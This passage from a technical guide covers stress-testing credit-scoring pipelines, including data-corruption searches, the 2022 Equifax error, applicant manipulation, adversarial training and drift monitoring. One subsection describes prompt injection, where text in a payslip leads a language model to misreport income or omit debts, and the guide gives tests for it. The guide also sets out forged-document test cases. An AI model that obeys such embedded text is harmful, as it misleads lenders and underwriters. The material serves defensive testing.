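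Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined how often gaps in data follow a pattern. They took 398 public census tables, in which more than 1,100 columns had gaps, and tried to predict from the other columns which values were missing. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns with gaps. The result may not carry over to loan applications. Some census questions don't apply to everyone, which produces predictable gaps, and a high F1 score is easy to reach when most of a column is empty. Still, a lender's data also tend to fail in patterns, for example among one bank's customers or in one payslip format.

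The same researchers measured how much the pattern of errors matters. They used a logistic regression model on a data set of personal incomes, with a cleaning tool to repair the gaps. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is no better than chance. When they corrupted the data at random 100 times and kept the worst result, AUC was 0.85 whether the errors affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the rows. When they chose the pattern of errors deliberately, AUC fell to 0.58 at 10% and 0.42 at 50%.

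### How SAVAGE finds a damaging pattern

A tool called SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) chose those patterns. It searches for the errors that damage a model most, within limits the user considers realistic. The user caps the share of rows that the tool may corrupt and picks a type of error: missing values, wrong labels (such as a defaulted loan recorded as repaid) or selection bias, in which some rows never enter the data.

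A dependency graph shows what each error depends on. It has one node for each clean field, one for its corrupted version, and further nodes for chance. An arrow from employment type to corrupted income means the probability or size of an income error depends on employment type. The graph does not show whether employment type affects income itself.

A corruption template turns the graph into a rule with a condition and a function *F*:

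corrupted value = *F*(the fields it depends on, chance) if the condition holds; otherwise, the original value.

An example for a lender would be "If the applicant is self-employed and earns less than 1,800 euros, delete the income with a probability of 95%." The template leaves open the employment type, the income limit and the probability, and the search fills them in. Because the result is a readable rule, someone who knows the data can reject it as unrealistic and run the search again.

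The search works on two levels. The upper level decides which fields the condition uses. It tries each field alone, keeps the most damaging few, extends each of them by one more field, and repeats this until the damage stops growing or the condition reaches a maximum length. This method is known as beam search. For every choice of fields, the lower level looks for the worst limits and probabilities. It tries some at random, separates the most harmful from the rest, and then favours values that are common in the harmful group and rare in the other, a form of Bayesian optimisation. In one line, SAVAGE looks for

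min over fields { min over parameters Ψ(*A*(*M*(training data)), test data) },

where *M* corrupts the training data, *A* is the pipeline that cleans the data and builds a model, and Ψ is the model's performance on the test data. SAVAGE treats *A* as a black box, which means that it needs only the data going in and the performance coming out. It can therefore test cleaning steps and decision trees, which defeat methods that need to follow the mathematics inside the model.

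The full experiments covered seven data sets, two of them about lending. One was used to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers, and the other to predict approval of 3.2 million mortgage applications. Zhu and colleagues built logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and small neural networks. They measured AUC, F1, the size of errors in numerical predictions, and differences between demographic groups.

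According to the paper's abstract, corrupting around 5% of the data severely damages performance, but most of the figures the paper discusses in detail are for 10% or more. With missing values in just under 10% of the rows, AUC fell by more than 0.05 for most cleaning methods, though Diffprep held up better on the credit card data. Filling gaps with the median did worse than filling them with the mean in every experiment, partly because deleting enough answers from a yes-or-no field can flip its median from one to zero. Wrong labels and selection bias did more damage than missing values. When they affected 15% of rows, AUC fell below 0.6 for every cleaning method on the personal-income data. For the mortgage applications, a search on a 1% sample took less than 20 minutes and found patterns of corruption that lowered AUC by more than 0.15 on the full data.

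Another reason random testing misses very harmful patterns is that they are rare. On an employee data set, Zhu and colleagues tested all 5,619 possible dependency graphs and tuned each one to lower AUC as much as possible. Only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more, while 87% lowered it by less than 0.08. A tester who picked 100 of these graphs at random would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the 16.

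Corruption patterns written by experts also did much less damage than those SAVAGE found. On medical data with 30% of rows corrupted, F1 was 0.87 with patterns from an earlier benchmark and 0.36 with the pattern SAVAGE found. SAVAGE's pattern deleted values only for certain people who had the disease, while the experts' patterns did not depend on the outcome. A lender should check its own records for similar patterns, such as files that become less complete after a borrower defaults.

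Methods meant to protect against bad data also fell short. Conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, and a lender might use it to refer uncertain applications for manual review. When up to 30% of the values in one column were missing, ranges with a 95% target contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Ranges from a version designed for missing values contained it 89% of the time.

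SAVAGE shows how bad an error could be but does not estimate how likely it is. In these experiments, it corrupted only one field at a time, so it would miss two small faults that do harm only together.

### From training data to live applications

SAVAGE corrupted the pipeline's training data and, with few exceptions, left the test cases clean. In the income example, the model was trained on good data and later received bad inputs, so the AUC results don't predict what a failed feed would do to the invented lender. JENGA, an older tool that Zhu and colleagues discuss, is closer to that situation because it keeps the training data clean and corrupts the cases given to the finished model.

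If the lender stores the 1,600 guessed incomes as if they were real, they will enter the training data for the next model. Because the applicants with guessed incomes default at a high rate, that model may learn to rate anyone with exactly the median income as risky. The lender can prevent this by marking every value it has filled in, and a tester can check whether the marks are still there when the data reach the model builders.

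A lender could also adapt the search itself by keeping the model fixed, corrupting past applications in a replay, and looking for the pattern of errors that causes the most wrong approvals without triggering any control. Each trial would be quick because the lender would not have to rebuild the model. Zhu and colleagues did not test this use, so a lender would have to find out whether the search finds anything its own staff would have missed.

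### The Equifax score error of 2022

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) states that the company had introduced "test code" into the live system. For certain scoring models, the server then calculated date-based variables from a fixed date instead of the current one. An industry source cited in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gave as examples the number of credit inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account. The scoring formulas calculated scores from these incorrect values, and lenders received scores that were in a valid format and looked plausible.

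The error lasted about three weeks. Equifax (2022) dated the fix to 6 April, while the consent order gives 8 April. The number of people affected depends on what is counted. About 4 million may belong to the class in a lawsuit over the error, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The CFPB reports that Equifax's analysis found more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores had dropped by 25 points or more. Equifax had earlier publicly reported fewer than 300,000 shifts of 25 points or more. That count probably includes increases, since Money's *Credit Score Snafu* reports that scores moved in both directions. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit offers.

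In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty that also covered long-standing failures in how it handled disputes. In August 2026 a US court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement of the lawsuit, with a final hearing due in January 2027. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

National Mortgage Professional, citing the same industry source, reported on 27 May 2022 that Equifax had first notified lenders of the error a week earlier. That was about nine weeks after the error began and six weeks after it was fixed. A lender that relied on Equifax to report the error therefore took about three times as long to learn of it as the error lasted.

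### Which lender-side check could have seen it

Format and range checks would not have caught the error, and a freshness check would have shown that the files were current. A monitor of the overall score distribution would probably have missed it too. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice to mortgage lenders, reported that about 12% of scores may have been affected. According to the industry source, fewer than 1% of the mortgage scores from the affected server changed by more than 20 points. At the invented lender, that would be fewer than 200 applicants a month, and the outcome would change only for those near a cutoff.

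A consistency check had the best chance of catching the fault. If, as Equifax maintained, the credit reports were correct, a lender that received both the report and the calculated variables could have used the oldest account's opening date to calculate its age on the day of the query, then compared the result with the age Equifax supplied. This check requires no knowledge of the scoring formula. Because the fault affected the date itself and not just a few customers' records, a small daily sample might have been enough.

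A lender that buys only the score cannot make this comparison, but it can agree with the bureau on a set of unchanging test files and query them every day. If 12% of ordinary scores changed and the test files resemble ordinary ones, a set of 20 has a 92% chance of containing at least one affected file, and a set of 50 is almost certain to contain one. The queries must go through the live scoring server, because a separate test installation may run different code. Scores move slightly as accounts age, so the lender needs some months of normal readings for comparison.

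Once a supplier reports an error, the lender has to find the decisions it affected. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) required corrected scores for the loans involved and based their pricing on those scores, but did not require lenders to reassess the decision to lend. It covered only existing loans, so a lender had only its own records to identify applicants it had refused because of a wrong score. A tester can check in advance whether a lender can find the affected applications by choosing a data source and two dates, requesting every application that used the source between those dates, including declined ones, and timing how long the lender takes to produce the list.

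## Testing against manipulated applications and documents

Some applicants enter false data to get a loan. Unlike accidental errors, which can raise or lower the PD of strong and weak applications alike, manipulation lowers it and comes mostly from people the pipeline would otherwise decline. These applicants can change only some fields. Each change takes money or effort or risks prosecution, and the result has to look plausible. A test that ignores these limits finds weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

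Manipulation can also spread. Suppose the invented lender, whose limit for lending against policy is 1.6 million euros, or 200 loans, grants five manipulated loans in one week. At a steady five a week, it would reach the limit in 40 weeks. If the trick becomes known and the number doubles every week, it would exceed the limit in the sixth week. A detection delay that is tolerable for a coding error may therefore be far too long for manipulation.

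### The cheapest change that flips a decision

A tester can treat manipulation as a search. Let *x* be a truthful application that the pipeline declines, *x*′ a changed version of it, and *c*(*x*, *x*′) what the change would cost the applicant. The search looks for

min *c*(*x*, *x*′)

among all versions *x*′ that the pipeline approves, that leave the fixed fields alone, and that obey the rules linking one field to another. At the invented lender, the fields fall into these groups:

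| Field | Kind | Treatment in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, age of the oldest account | Fixed | Never changes |
| Debts and missed payments | Verified at the bureau | Stay as reported; a false identity is a separate test |
| Take-home pay | Self-declared, then verified | May change, but the verification step runs on the result |
| Rent, household type | Self-declared | May change within the permitted values |
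| Remaining income, share of income that goes to debt | Calculated | The software recalculates them after every change |

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) excludes fixed and highly audited fields from manipulation. Excluding audited fields is reasonable in a study of the model alone, but a lender that excludes them when testing its whole pipeline assumes that its verification works, which is one of the things it should be testing.

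In the first section's example, the affordability rule declines an applicant because a rent of 1,400 euros leaves only 600 a month. The search finds that a declared rent of 1,200 euros would reverse the decision. If nobody checks the rent, misstating it takes almost no effort, so the lender needs another check there, for example against the rent payments in the account data. Paying off the car loan would also reverse the decision, because it would leave the applicant 850 euros a month. The tester should not count this as manipulation, since the applicant's finances would have improved and the approval would be correct.

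### A search on a bank's own scoring system

A tester can find the easiest way past a single rule by hand, but a model combines dozens of fields, so the search needs a program. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on a real system in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. They knew of no earlier attack test on an industrial system in finance. The bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used a random forest of 500 decision trees to approve overdrafts. Employees reviewed rejected requests and could overrule the model. The model used 46 features, of which the researchers treated 16 as changeable.

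The first tests used three established attacks that ignore the links between fields. These flipped the model's decision in 17% to 80% of cases, but every altered request broke a rule. The bank's actual rules are confidential, but the paper gives a comparable one: the debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

The researchers' own method, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It takes a rejected request, creates 40 variants by changing the 16 features at random, and gives each variant a score, where lower is better. With the terms suitably scaled, the score is

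2 × probability of rejection + distance from the original + 100 × (1 / amount) + 1,000 × rule violations.

The algorithm compares variants in pairs and keeps the better one. It then mixes the values of the variants it kept to make new ones, changes some values at random, and repeats this 10,000 times. Rule violations are weighted heavily, so the algorithm favours requests that could really occur.

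The researchers started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. For 17.2% of them, the search found a version that obeyed every rule and that the model approved. For 8.45%, the overdraft also exceeded 1,000 currency units, the smallest amount they considered relevant. Without the distance term, the search found no valid request at all, because the versions it produced were too unlike real customers.

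They then rebuilt the model with successful manipulations in the training data, labelled as rejections. The same search, started from 4,000 new requests, found no successful manipulations. But they repeated only the attack that the model had been trained to resist. The 8.45% is also hard to translate into real fraud, since the search had access to the model's probability after each of several hundred thousand attempts per request, whereas a customer sees a few yes-or-no answers.

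### How far retraining helps

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on manipulated examples, using 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, a US platform where investors funded loans to individuals. The study attacked five types of neural network without changing 19 features that the platform controlled. The networks classified 66% to 70% of cases correctly before the attack and 0% to 54% under attack. Adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under attack from 8% to 70%, but lowered another's from 54% to 12%. A third network stopped working even on unmanipulated applications after the training. A lender therefore cannot assume that the defence will protect its own model without testing it, particularly if the model uses decision trees, which the benchmark did not cover.

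Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, examined whether training against one attack protects against others. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models, here adapted to tables). The attacks could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of card limits in use, loan purpose and postcode.

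Two of the four attacks, FGSM and PGD, push the values in the direction that most lowers the predicted risk, up to a fixed limit. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the cutoff. Salt-and-pepper noise moves some values to their extremes without using any knowledge of the model. Against models without adversarial training, the attacks lowered AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.855 and 0.878. The share of later defaults that the model recognised often fell more sharply, as the results for the transformer show:

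| Training | Honest data | FGSM | Salt-and-pepper | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 66% | 74% | 51% |
| Against FGSM | 68% | 94% | 66% | 65% |
| Against a mix of attacks | 75% | 95% | 73% | 76% |

The 94% and 95% figures look too good, since the model recognises more defaulters when they manipulate their applications than when they are honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the values by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The share of good loans recognised is the same with and without this attack, which suggests that the researchers altered only the applications of people who later defaulted. The model could then treat any trace of manipulation as a sign of default. Real applicants exaggerate by different amounts, and some who exaggerate repay their loans.

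The DeepFool column is more informative. Under that attack, mixed training restored the transformer's performance but did not fully restore the neural network's. The neural network recognised 75% of defaults with ordinary training, 63% after training against FGSM and 71% after mixed training. A validator should therefore ask for results on an attack that the developers did not use in training, run afresh against the rebuilt model.

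*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) reports that adding engineered constraints to the model was as effective a defence as retraining it.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) examines whether models are easier to manipulate when the economy is under strain. Baviskar used stock market volatility to divide 2014 and 2015 into calm and turbulent periods, then built separate models from the Lending Club loans made in each. The same attack lowered AUC by 0.045 in the calm periods and by 0.088 in the turbulent ones, a ratio of 1.97.

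This is weak evidence. Before the attack, both models had an AUC of 1.0000, which a genuine forecast of default could hardly achieve. Baviskar attributes this to features that separate the two groups easily, but some of the features may have revealed the outcome. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data have this flaw. (The AUC of 0.90 in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues is also high enough to justify checking for it.) Moreover, accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in the calm periods. A lender has some reason to repeat its manipulation tests on applications from a downturn, but it should not plan on a factor of two.

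### Attacks on fields no applicant controls

A lender may object that many of these attacks alter fields no applicant controls. Baviskar did not limit the attack to fields an applicant can change. Niewzwaag and colleagues did, but they counted card balances as changeable, even though a lender can usually get those from a bureau.

The size of the changes is also a problem. FGSM and PGD could move each number by a tenth of its range, and the highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million. If that record remained after data cleaning, the attacks could add $870,000 to an applicant's income. Even if the researchers had capped incomes at $250,000, the attacks could add $25,000, a third of the average income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect feasibility, incentives or a lender's verification.

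I̶gnoring such limits can also make a system look safer than it is.

If BGL BNP Paribas had run only the three established attacks and discarded the invalid requests, it would have counted no successes, yet the search that obeyed the rules succeeded hundreds of times. Simonetto and colleagues found that, in models without adversarial training, resistance to unrestricted attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obey the rules. *CaFA* (2025) describes a method that learns such rules from the data, and its peer reviewers noted that the method could often find attacks that comply with them.

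Cost-aware threat models answer the objection more directly. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the mathematical distance between two applications says little about how hard it is to get from one to the other. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, for example, but switching has a price. In their model, an attacker goes ahead only if

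*g* − *c* ≥ *τ*,

where *g* is the gain from a successful attack, *c* its cost and *τ* the smallest profit that makes it worthwhile. A field that nobody can change has an infinite cost and drops out of the search.

The lender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Kireev and colleagues also found that defences that treat all attacks as equally important can weaken protection against attackers who gain more from some targets than others. A lender should therefore report results by loan amount, since a weakness that affects only the largest loans may not show up in an average.

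### Forged documents and invented identities

How hard it is for an applicant to get away with a false statement depends largely on verification, which needs its own test. The tester prepares false documents for invented people and uses them only in the copy environment.

| Test case | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Payslip with one altered figure | Comparison with salary payments in the account data |
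| Payslip from a company that does not exist | Company register |
| Genuine payslip of another person | Match with the verified identity |
| Identity with no trace outside the application | Outside records |
| Invented identity with a short credit record | Sources other than the bureau, and proof that the applicant is that person |
| Ten plausible applications that share a bank account | Comparison across applications |

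An invented identity can have a credit record because a credit bureau stores what lenders report, including loans to people who don't exist. A match at the bureau is therefore weak proof of identity. A bank statement that the applicant uploads is weak proof of income, since someone who forges a payslip can forge a matching statement, so the account data should come directly from the bank. For linked applications, the tester can vary the size of the group and record the smallest one that the control detects.

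The test set also needs genuine documents, including poor scans and unusual layouts. Suppose 1% of the invented lender's 20,000 monthly applications contain a forgery, and the check flags 95% of those and 2% of the honest applications. It then flags 190 forged applications and 396 honest ones each month. About two in three alerts are false, so an alert should lead to a referral or a request for further proof, not an automatic decline.

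The two obvious sources of forgeries for testing are both biased. Forgeries made by testers may be cruder than real ones, and the confirmed cases in the lender's files include only forgeries that somebody caught. Undetected loans to invented people may be recorded as ordinary defaults. The lender can look for them by investigating a sample of loans on which the borrower never made a payment.

### Text that acts as an instruction

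A language model that reads a payslip receives both the lender's instructions and the document's contents as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in the document can therefore act as an instruction, for example to report a different income or leave a debt out of the summary. This is called prompt injection, and unlike forgery, it may involve a document in which every figure is correct.

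The basic test uses pairs of files that are identical except for inserted text with no financial information. The extracted values, the summary and the decision should be the same for both. The tester tries the text both where a human reader would see it and where only software would read it. The tester also runs each version several times, because some decisions vary by chance.

A useful first test is to put a harmless instruction in the document, such as one to include a certain code word in the summary. If the word appears, the model has followed an instruction from the document, even if the decision did not change. If it never appears, the tester has learned little about other wordings. An attacker can choose the wording and keep trying, so 300 failed attempts do not show that the next one will fail.

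In a stronger test, which does not depend on wording, the tester assumes that an attacker controls the model completely. The tester replaces the model's output with the most favourable answer the format allows and checks whether the rest of the pipeline still prevents a wrong approval. At the invented lender, the tester would replace a monthly income of 1,500 euros with 20,000, the highest value the range check accepts. The comparison with the account data should then stop the application.

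A pipeline can pass this test only if the model's role is limited. The model should fill in fixed fields, ordinary software should apply the cutoffs and rules, and an independent source should confirm the important values. A system like LendNova, which scores raw text directly, lacks this separation. If a model writes a summary for a human underwriter, as TD's mortgage agent does, the test has to include the underwriter, who may approve a loan because the summary omits a debt.

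### What counts as a pass

A pipeline passes if flipping a decision costs more than it gains, or if verification catches the change before the lender pays out. The two conditions can be combined. If verification catches a share *q* of attempts, and the attacker bears the cost *c* either way, manipulation does not pay as long as

(1 − *q*) × *g* < *c*.

For someone who never intends to repay the invented lender's average loan, *g* is 8,000 euros. If the lender estimates that a convincing set of false documents costs at least 300 euros, verification has to catch more than 96.25% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. Without any checks, the attack is profitable unless it costs more than 8,000 euros, which is unlikely for a false statement about rent. Verification therefore has to provide most of the protection, and making the model harder to fool can only add to it.

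A small test cannot establish such a high catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that *q* exceeds 96.25%, verification must catch all of 79 test forgeries, or 124 of 125. The result applies only to the kind of forgery tested. The tester should calculate *q* separately for each kind, because an attacker will choose the one that works best.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. But an applicant who learns from a refusal which check the application failed may succeed next time. The tester should therefore correct the detected flaw in some of the caught applications, submit them again, and use the catch rate from this second round if it is lower.

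## Testing whether monitoring notices drift in time

Applicants and their finances also change without anyone cheating, so a model built on earlier borrowers may stop fitting new ones. Lenders use monitors to watch for this drift. A tester has to find out how large a change must be before the monitors detect it, how long they take, and whether anyone acts on the alarm.

Population drift is a change in who applies, and so in P(*X*), the distribution of the applicants' data *X*. If the invented lender starts advertising on a comparison website, it may attract more people with high debts. The model can still estimate each person's risk correctly. Concept drift is a change in how the data relate to default, and so in P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of default *Y* for given data. If living costs rise, people with the same income and debts as last year's applicants may default more often, which would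 make the model's PDs too low.

A variable can also shift when neither the applicants nor their risk has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender entering the market and querying everyone's bureau file for marketing. Every applicant gains a credit inquiry, and a model that treats inquiries as a sign of risk rates them all as riskier.

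### The population stability index

The most widely used drift monitor is the population stability index (PSI), a number that measures how far the current spread of scores or inputs has moved from a reference spread. The lender divides the reference group into bands and calculates the share of applicants in each band, then and now:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share).

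The sum runs over all bands. In this invented example, the bands divide the lender's applicants by PD, and each held 20% of them in the reference period:

| Average PD in the band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 4% | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 6% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 12% | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 25% | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |

The PSI is about 0.03. By convention, a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. The lender would still notice this shift, because it automatically approves applicants in the first three bands, and their share has fallen from 60% to 53%. That reduces automatic approvals from 12,000 a month to 10,600. If the shares had moved the other way, to 25, 22, 20, 18 and 15%, the PSI would be the same but automatic approvals would have risen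 to 13,400. Because PSI measures the size of a shift but not its direction, a lender should read it together with the approval count.

### Where the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 fail

The customary limits come from practitioners' texts. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace them to a work by Lewis, while *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) cites a 2006 text by Siddiqi. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that lenders use the limits without reference to how often those limits raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

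Both rates depend on the number of applicants. Two samples from the same population never have exactly the same shares, so PSI is above zero even without drift. With *B* bands and samples of *n* and *m* applicants, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*). Its expected value is therefore (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, tested this earlier result on simulated samples from identical populations. A test based on it, set to give false alarms in 5% of comparisons, gave them in 3.9% to 6.4%, depending on the sample sizes. For ten bands and no real change, the formula gives:

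| Applicants in each sample | Expected PSI | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Value exceeded in 5% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 20,000 | 0.0009 | practically none | 0.0017 |

With 100 applicants in each sample, about five in six comparisons pass 0.10 by chance. A lender that calculates PSI separately for a small branch will get alarms almost every month. (The formula is only a rough guide for such small samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 applicants in each and an expected count of at least five in every band.)

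With large samples, a fixed PSI limit can miss real drift. In the simulations, the chi-square test detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in 32% of trials with samples of 200 and in 96% with samples of 1,000. For normally distributed scores, such a shift produces a PSI of only about 0.06, so a lender with 20,000 applicants a month that relies on the limit of 0.10 would miss it. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) also conclude in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* that fixed limits indicate that a new model is needed too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

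Replacing the limits with a significance test does not solve the problem for a large lender, because with so much data the test flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an attribute that splits 50 to 50 when a model is built and 50.5 to 49.5 later, with 100,000 people in each sample. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the attribute is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would call it unstable. A lender that tests 40 variables a month at the 5% level should also expect two false alarms a month even if nothing has changed.

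It is better to start from the smallest change that matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss one alternative that compares the largest relative change in any band with a limit the lender sets according to what an inaccurate model would cost it. In the five-band example, the largest change is 25%. They also suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions. Here it is 93%, so 7% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old distribution, a figure managers can understand without knowing any statistics.

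### Why PSI can stay flat while defaults rise

PSI uses no repayment data, so it stays the same if the same kinds of people apply but more of them default. Population changes can also offset each other. If applicants' incomes and debts both rise, the spread of PDs may hardly move, so the lender needs a PSI for each important input as well as for the score.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the blind spot with 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on loans from 2008 and followed the later years with four monitors that need no outcome data. When Solozobov changed up to 25% of the outcomes and left the applicants' data alone, none of the monitors' readings changed. The result was certain in advance, but it illustrates that no number of such monitors can replace repayment data.

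Similarly, for the unaltered loans, the PSI of the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.70 between 2013 and 2016 while the default rate rose from 16% to 24%. Part of that rise may be artificial. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* that their Lending Club data contain only loans with settled outcomes. A loan from 2016 that the borrower was still repaying would be missing, while one that had defaulted would be included. The two studies count almost the same number of loans for 2013, so the problem probably affects both.

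PSI can also raise an alarm when there is no sign that the model has worsened. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016. The PSI for revolving utilisation, the share of their card limits that borrowers use, rose from 0.097 to 0.331 within a year, moving from "no substantial change" to "substantial". The PSI for the interest rate rose from 0.074 to 0.153, which may reflect changes in the lender's pricing as much as changes in the borrowers. The study concludes that drift alone does not establish that a model has deteriorated.

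### Ranking and calibration

Once outcomes are known, the lender can test the model itself by checking its ranking and calibration, either of which can worsen without the other. AUC measures ranking, or how well the model separates riskier borrowers from safer ones. Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match actual ones.

Shoeibi and colleagues trained three kinds of model on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. AUC was between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans, so the models ranked borrowers no worse than before. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and predicted and actual rates in ten equal groups of borrowers now differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding the same constant to every *z* reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 3 points. The researchers derived that constant from the actual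 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made the loans.

Such a miscalibration matters because lenders compare the PD with fixed cutoffs. Suppose that 5% of the invented lender's automatically approved borrowers default instead of the predicted 4%, and that the whole difference is a constant in *z*. The constant is

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ 0.23.

An applicant whom the model rates at an 8% probability of default (PD) now has a true PD of about 9.9%, and the model rates an applicant with a true PD of 8% at 6.4%. The system therefore automatically approves everyone with a stated PD between 6.4% and 8%, though the policy calls for referring them. AUC would not reveal this error because the order of the applicants has not changed.

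Errors can also offset each other in the total. If the 12,000 approved loans are split into three bands of 4,000 with PDs of 2%, 4% and 6%, the lender expects 80, 160 and 240 defaults. If the actual numbers are 120, 160 and 200, the total is still 480, but defaults in the safest band exceed the forecast by 4.5 standard deviations. The lender should therefore test calibration in each band.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (one for default, zero for repayment), depends on the default rate as well as the two properties. In the study by Shoeibi and colleagues, it worsened by 0.047 to 0.049 from 2013 to 2016. Predicting each year's average default rate for every borrower would have produced nearly the same change, from 0.132 to 0.179. A worse Brier score after a rise in defaults is therefore weak evidence that the model has become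 worse at predicting who defaults.

Sample size limits the ranking test as well. If AUC is about 0.65, one month of the invented lender's loans, with 480 defaults, gives an estimate accurate only to within about 0.027 either way. Shoeibi and colleagues treat a drop of less than 0.02 as stable. A lender that applied their limit to single months would mostly be measuring noise, so it should pool several months of loans.

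### Outcomes that come late or never

Calibration tests are a powerful but slow way to detect drift. If 5% of 12,000 loans default instead of 4%, the lender has 600 defaults instead of 480. The standard deviation is about 21.5 defaults, so the difference is 5.6 standard deviations, too large for chance to plausibly explain. But the lender sees the full difference only after a year.

Early arrears, meaning payments missed in the first three months, give a faster but weaker signal. If they rise from the normal 1% of the invented lender's loans to 1.25%, the count goes from 120 to 150, an increase of 2.75 standard deviations. The next table gives the approximate chance that an alarm set at three standard deviations sounds, depending on how many months of lending the lender pools. The table assumes that borrowers fall behind independently, but arrears cluster, for example after a sudden economic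 shock, so the lender should estimate the normal variation from its own history.

| Early arrears | One month of loans | Two months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no drift) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.1% | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| 1.25% | 41% | 79% | 94% |
| 1.5% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the drift starts with loans granted in January, the January and February loans will both have three months of history by the end of May, and the alarm at 1.25% will probably have sounded. The January loans won't have twelve months of history until the following January. Each month of lending adds 120 expected defaults. With a loss of 70% on an average loan of 8,000 euros, the expected loss is 672,000 euros for each month of lending, which adds up to 3.4 million euros by the end of May and 8.7 million by the following January.

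Early arrears are a useful signal only if they still predict default. A new due date for the first instalment could raise arrears without raising defaults, and a payment holiday could hide arrears. The tester should compare early arrears with later defaults for several past years and check whether the lender repeats this comparison whenever it changes its repayment terms.

Waiting does not show whether declined applicants would have repaid, because they have no loan to repay. If people with short credit histories become safer, a lender that declines most of them will not find out. Ranking and calibration results cover only approved borrowers, meaning those the model rated as safe and those reviewers let through. Some lenders use reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to declined applicants. These estimates depend on assumptions about how declined applicants resemble approved borrowers,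 so they are not an independent check on the model.

Direct evidence requires a live trial in which the lender approves a small random sample of applicants who are just above the cutoff and pass the affordability rule. At an average PD of 17%, each loan would cost the invented lender an expected 952 euros before interest. A sample of 400 would cost about 380,000 euros and measure the group's default rate to within about four percentage points. That is expensive for a rough estimate, and debt will harm some borrowers who cannot repay it, so a trial makes sense mainly when the lender has another reason to suspect that the model misjudges the group.

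### Injecting drift to test the monitor

Calculations of this kind show what a monitor could detect under ideal conditions. The tester measures its actual performance by replaying past applications and their outcomes after adding a drift of known size and starting date. The replay has to withhold each outcome until the date the lender would have learned of it. If the monitor receives a loan's default on the day of approval, the test will greatly overstate how quickly it detects drift.

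| Injected change | How to build it | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Population drift | Select applicants with high debts more often | PSI and approval counts move |
| Concept drift | Mark extra loans in one group as in arrears and later as defaulted | Early arrears react, then calibration |
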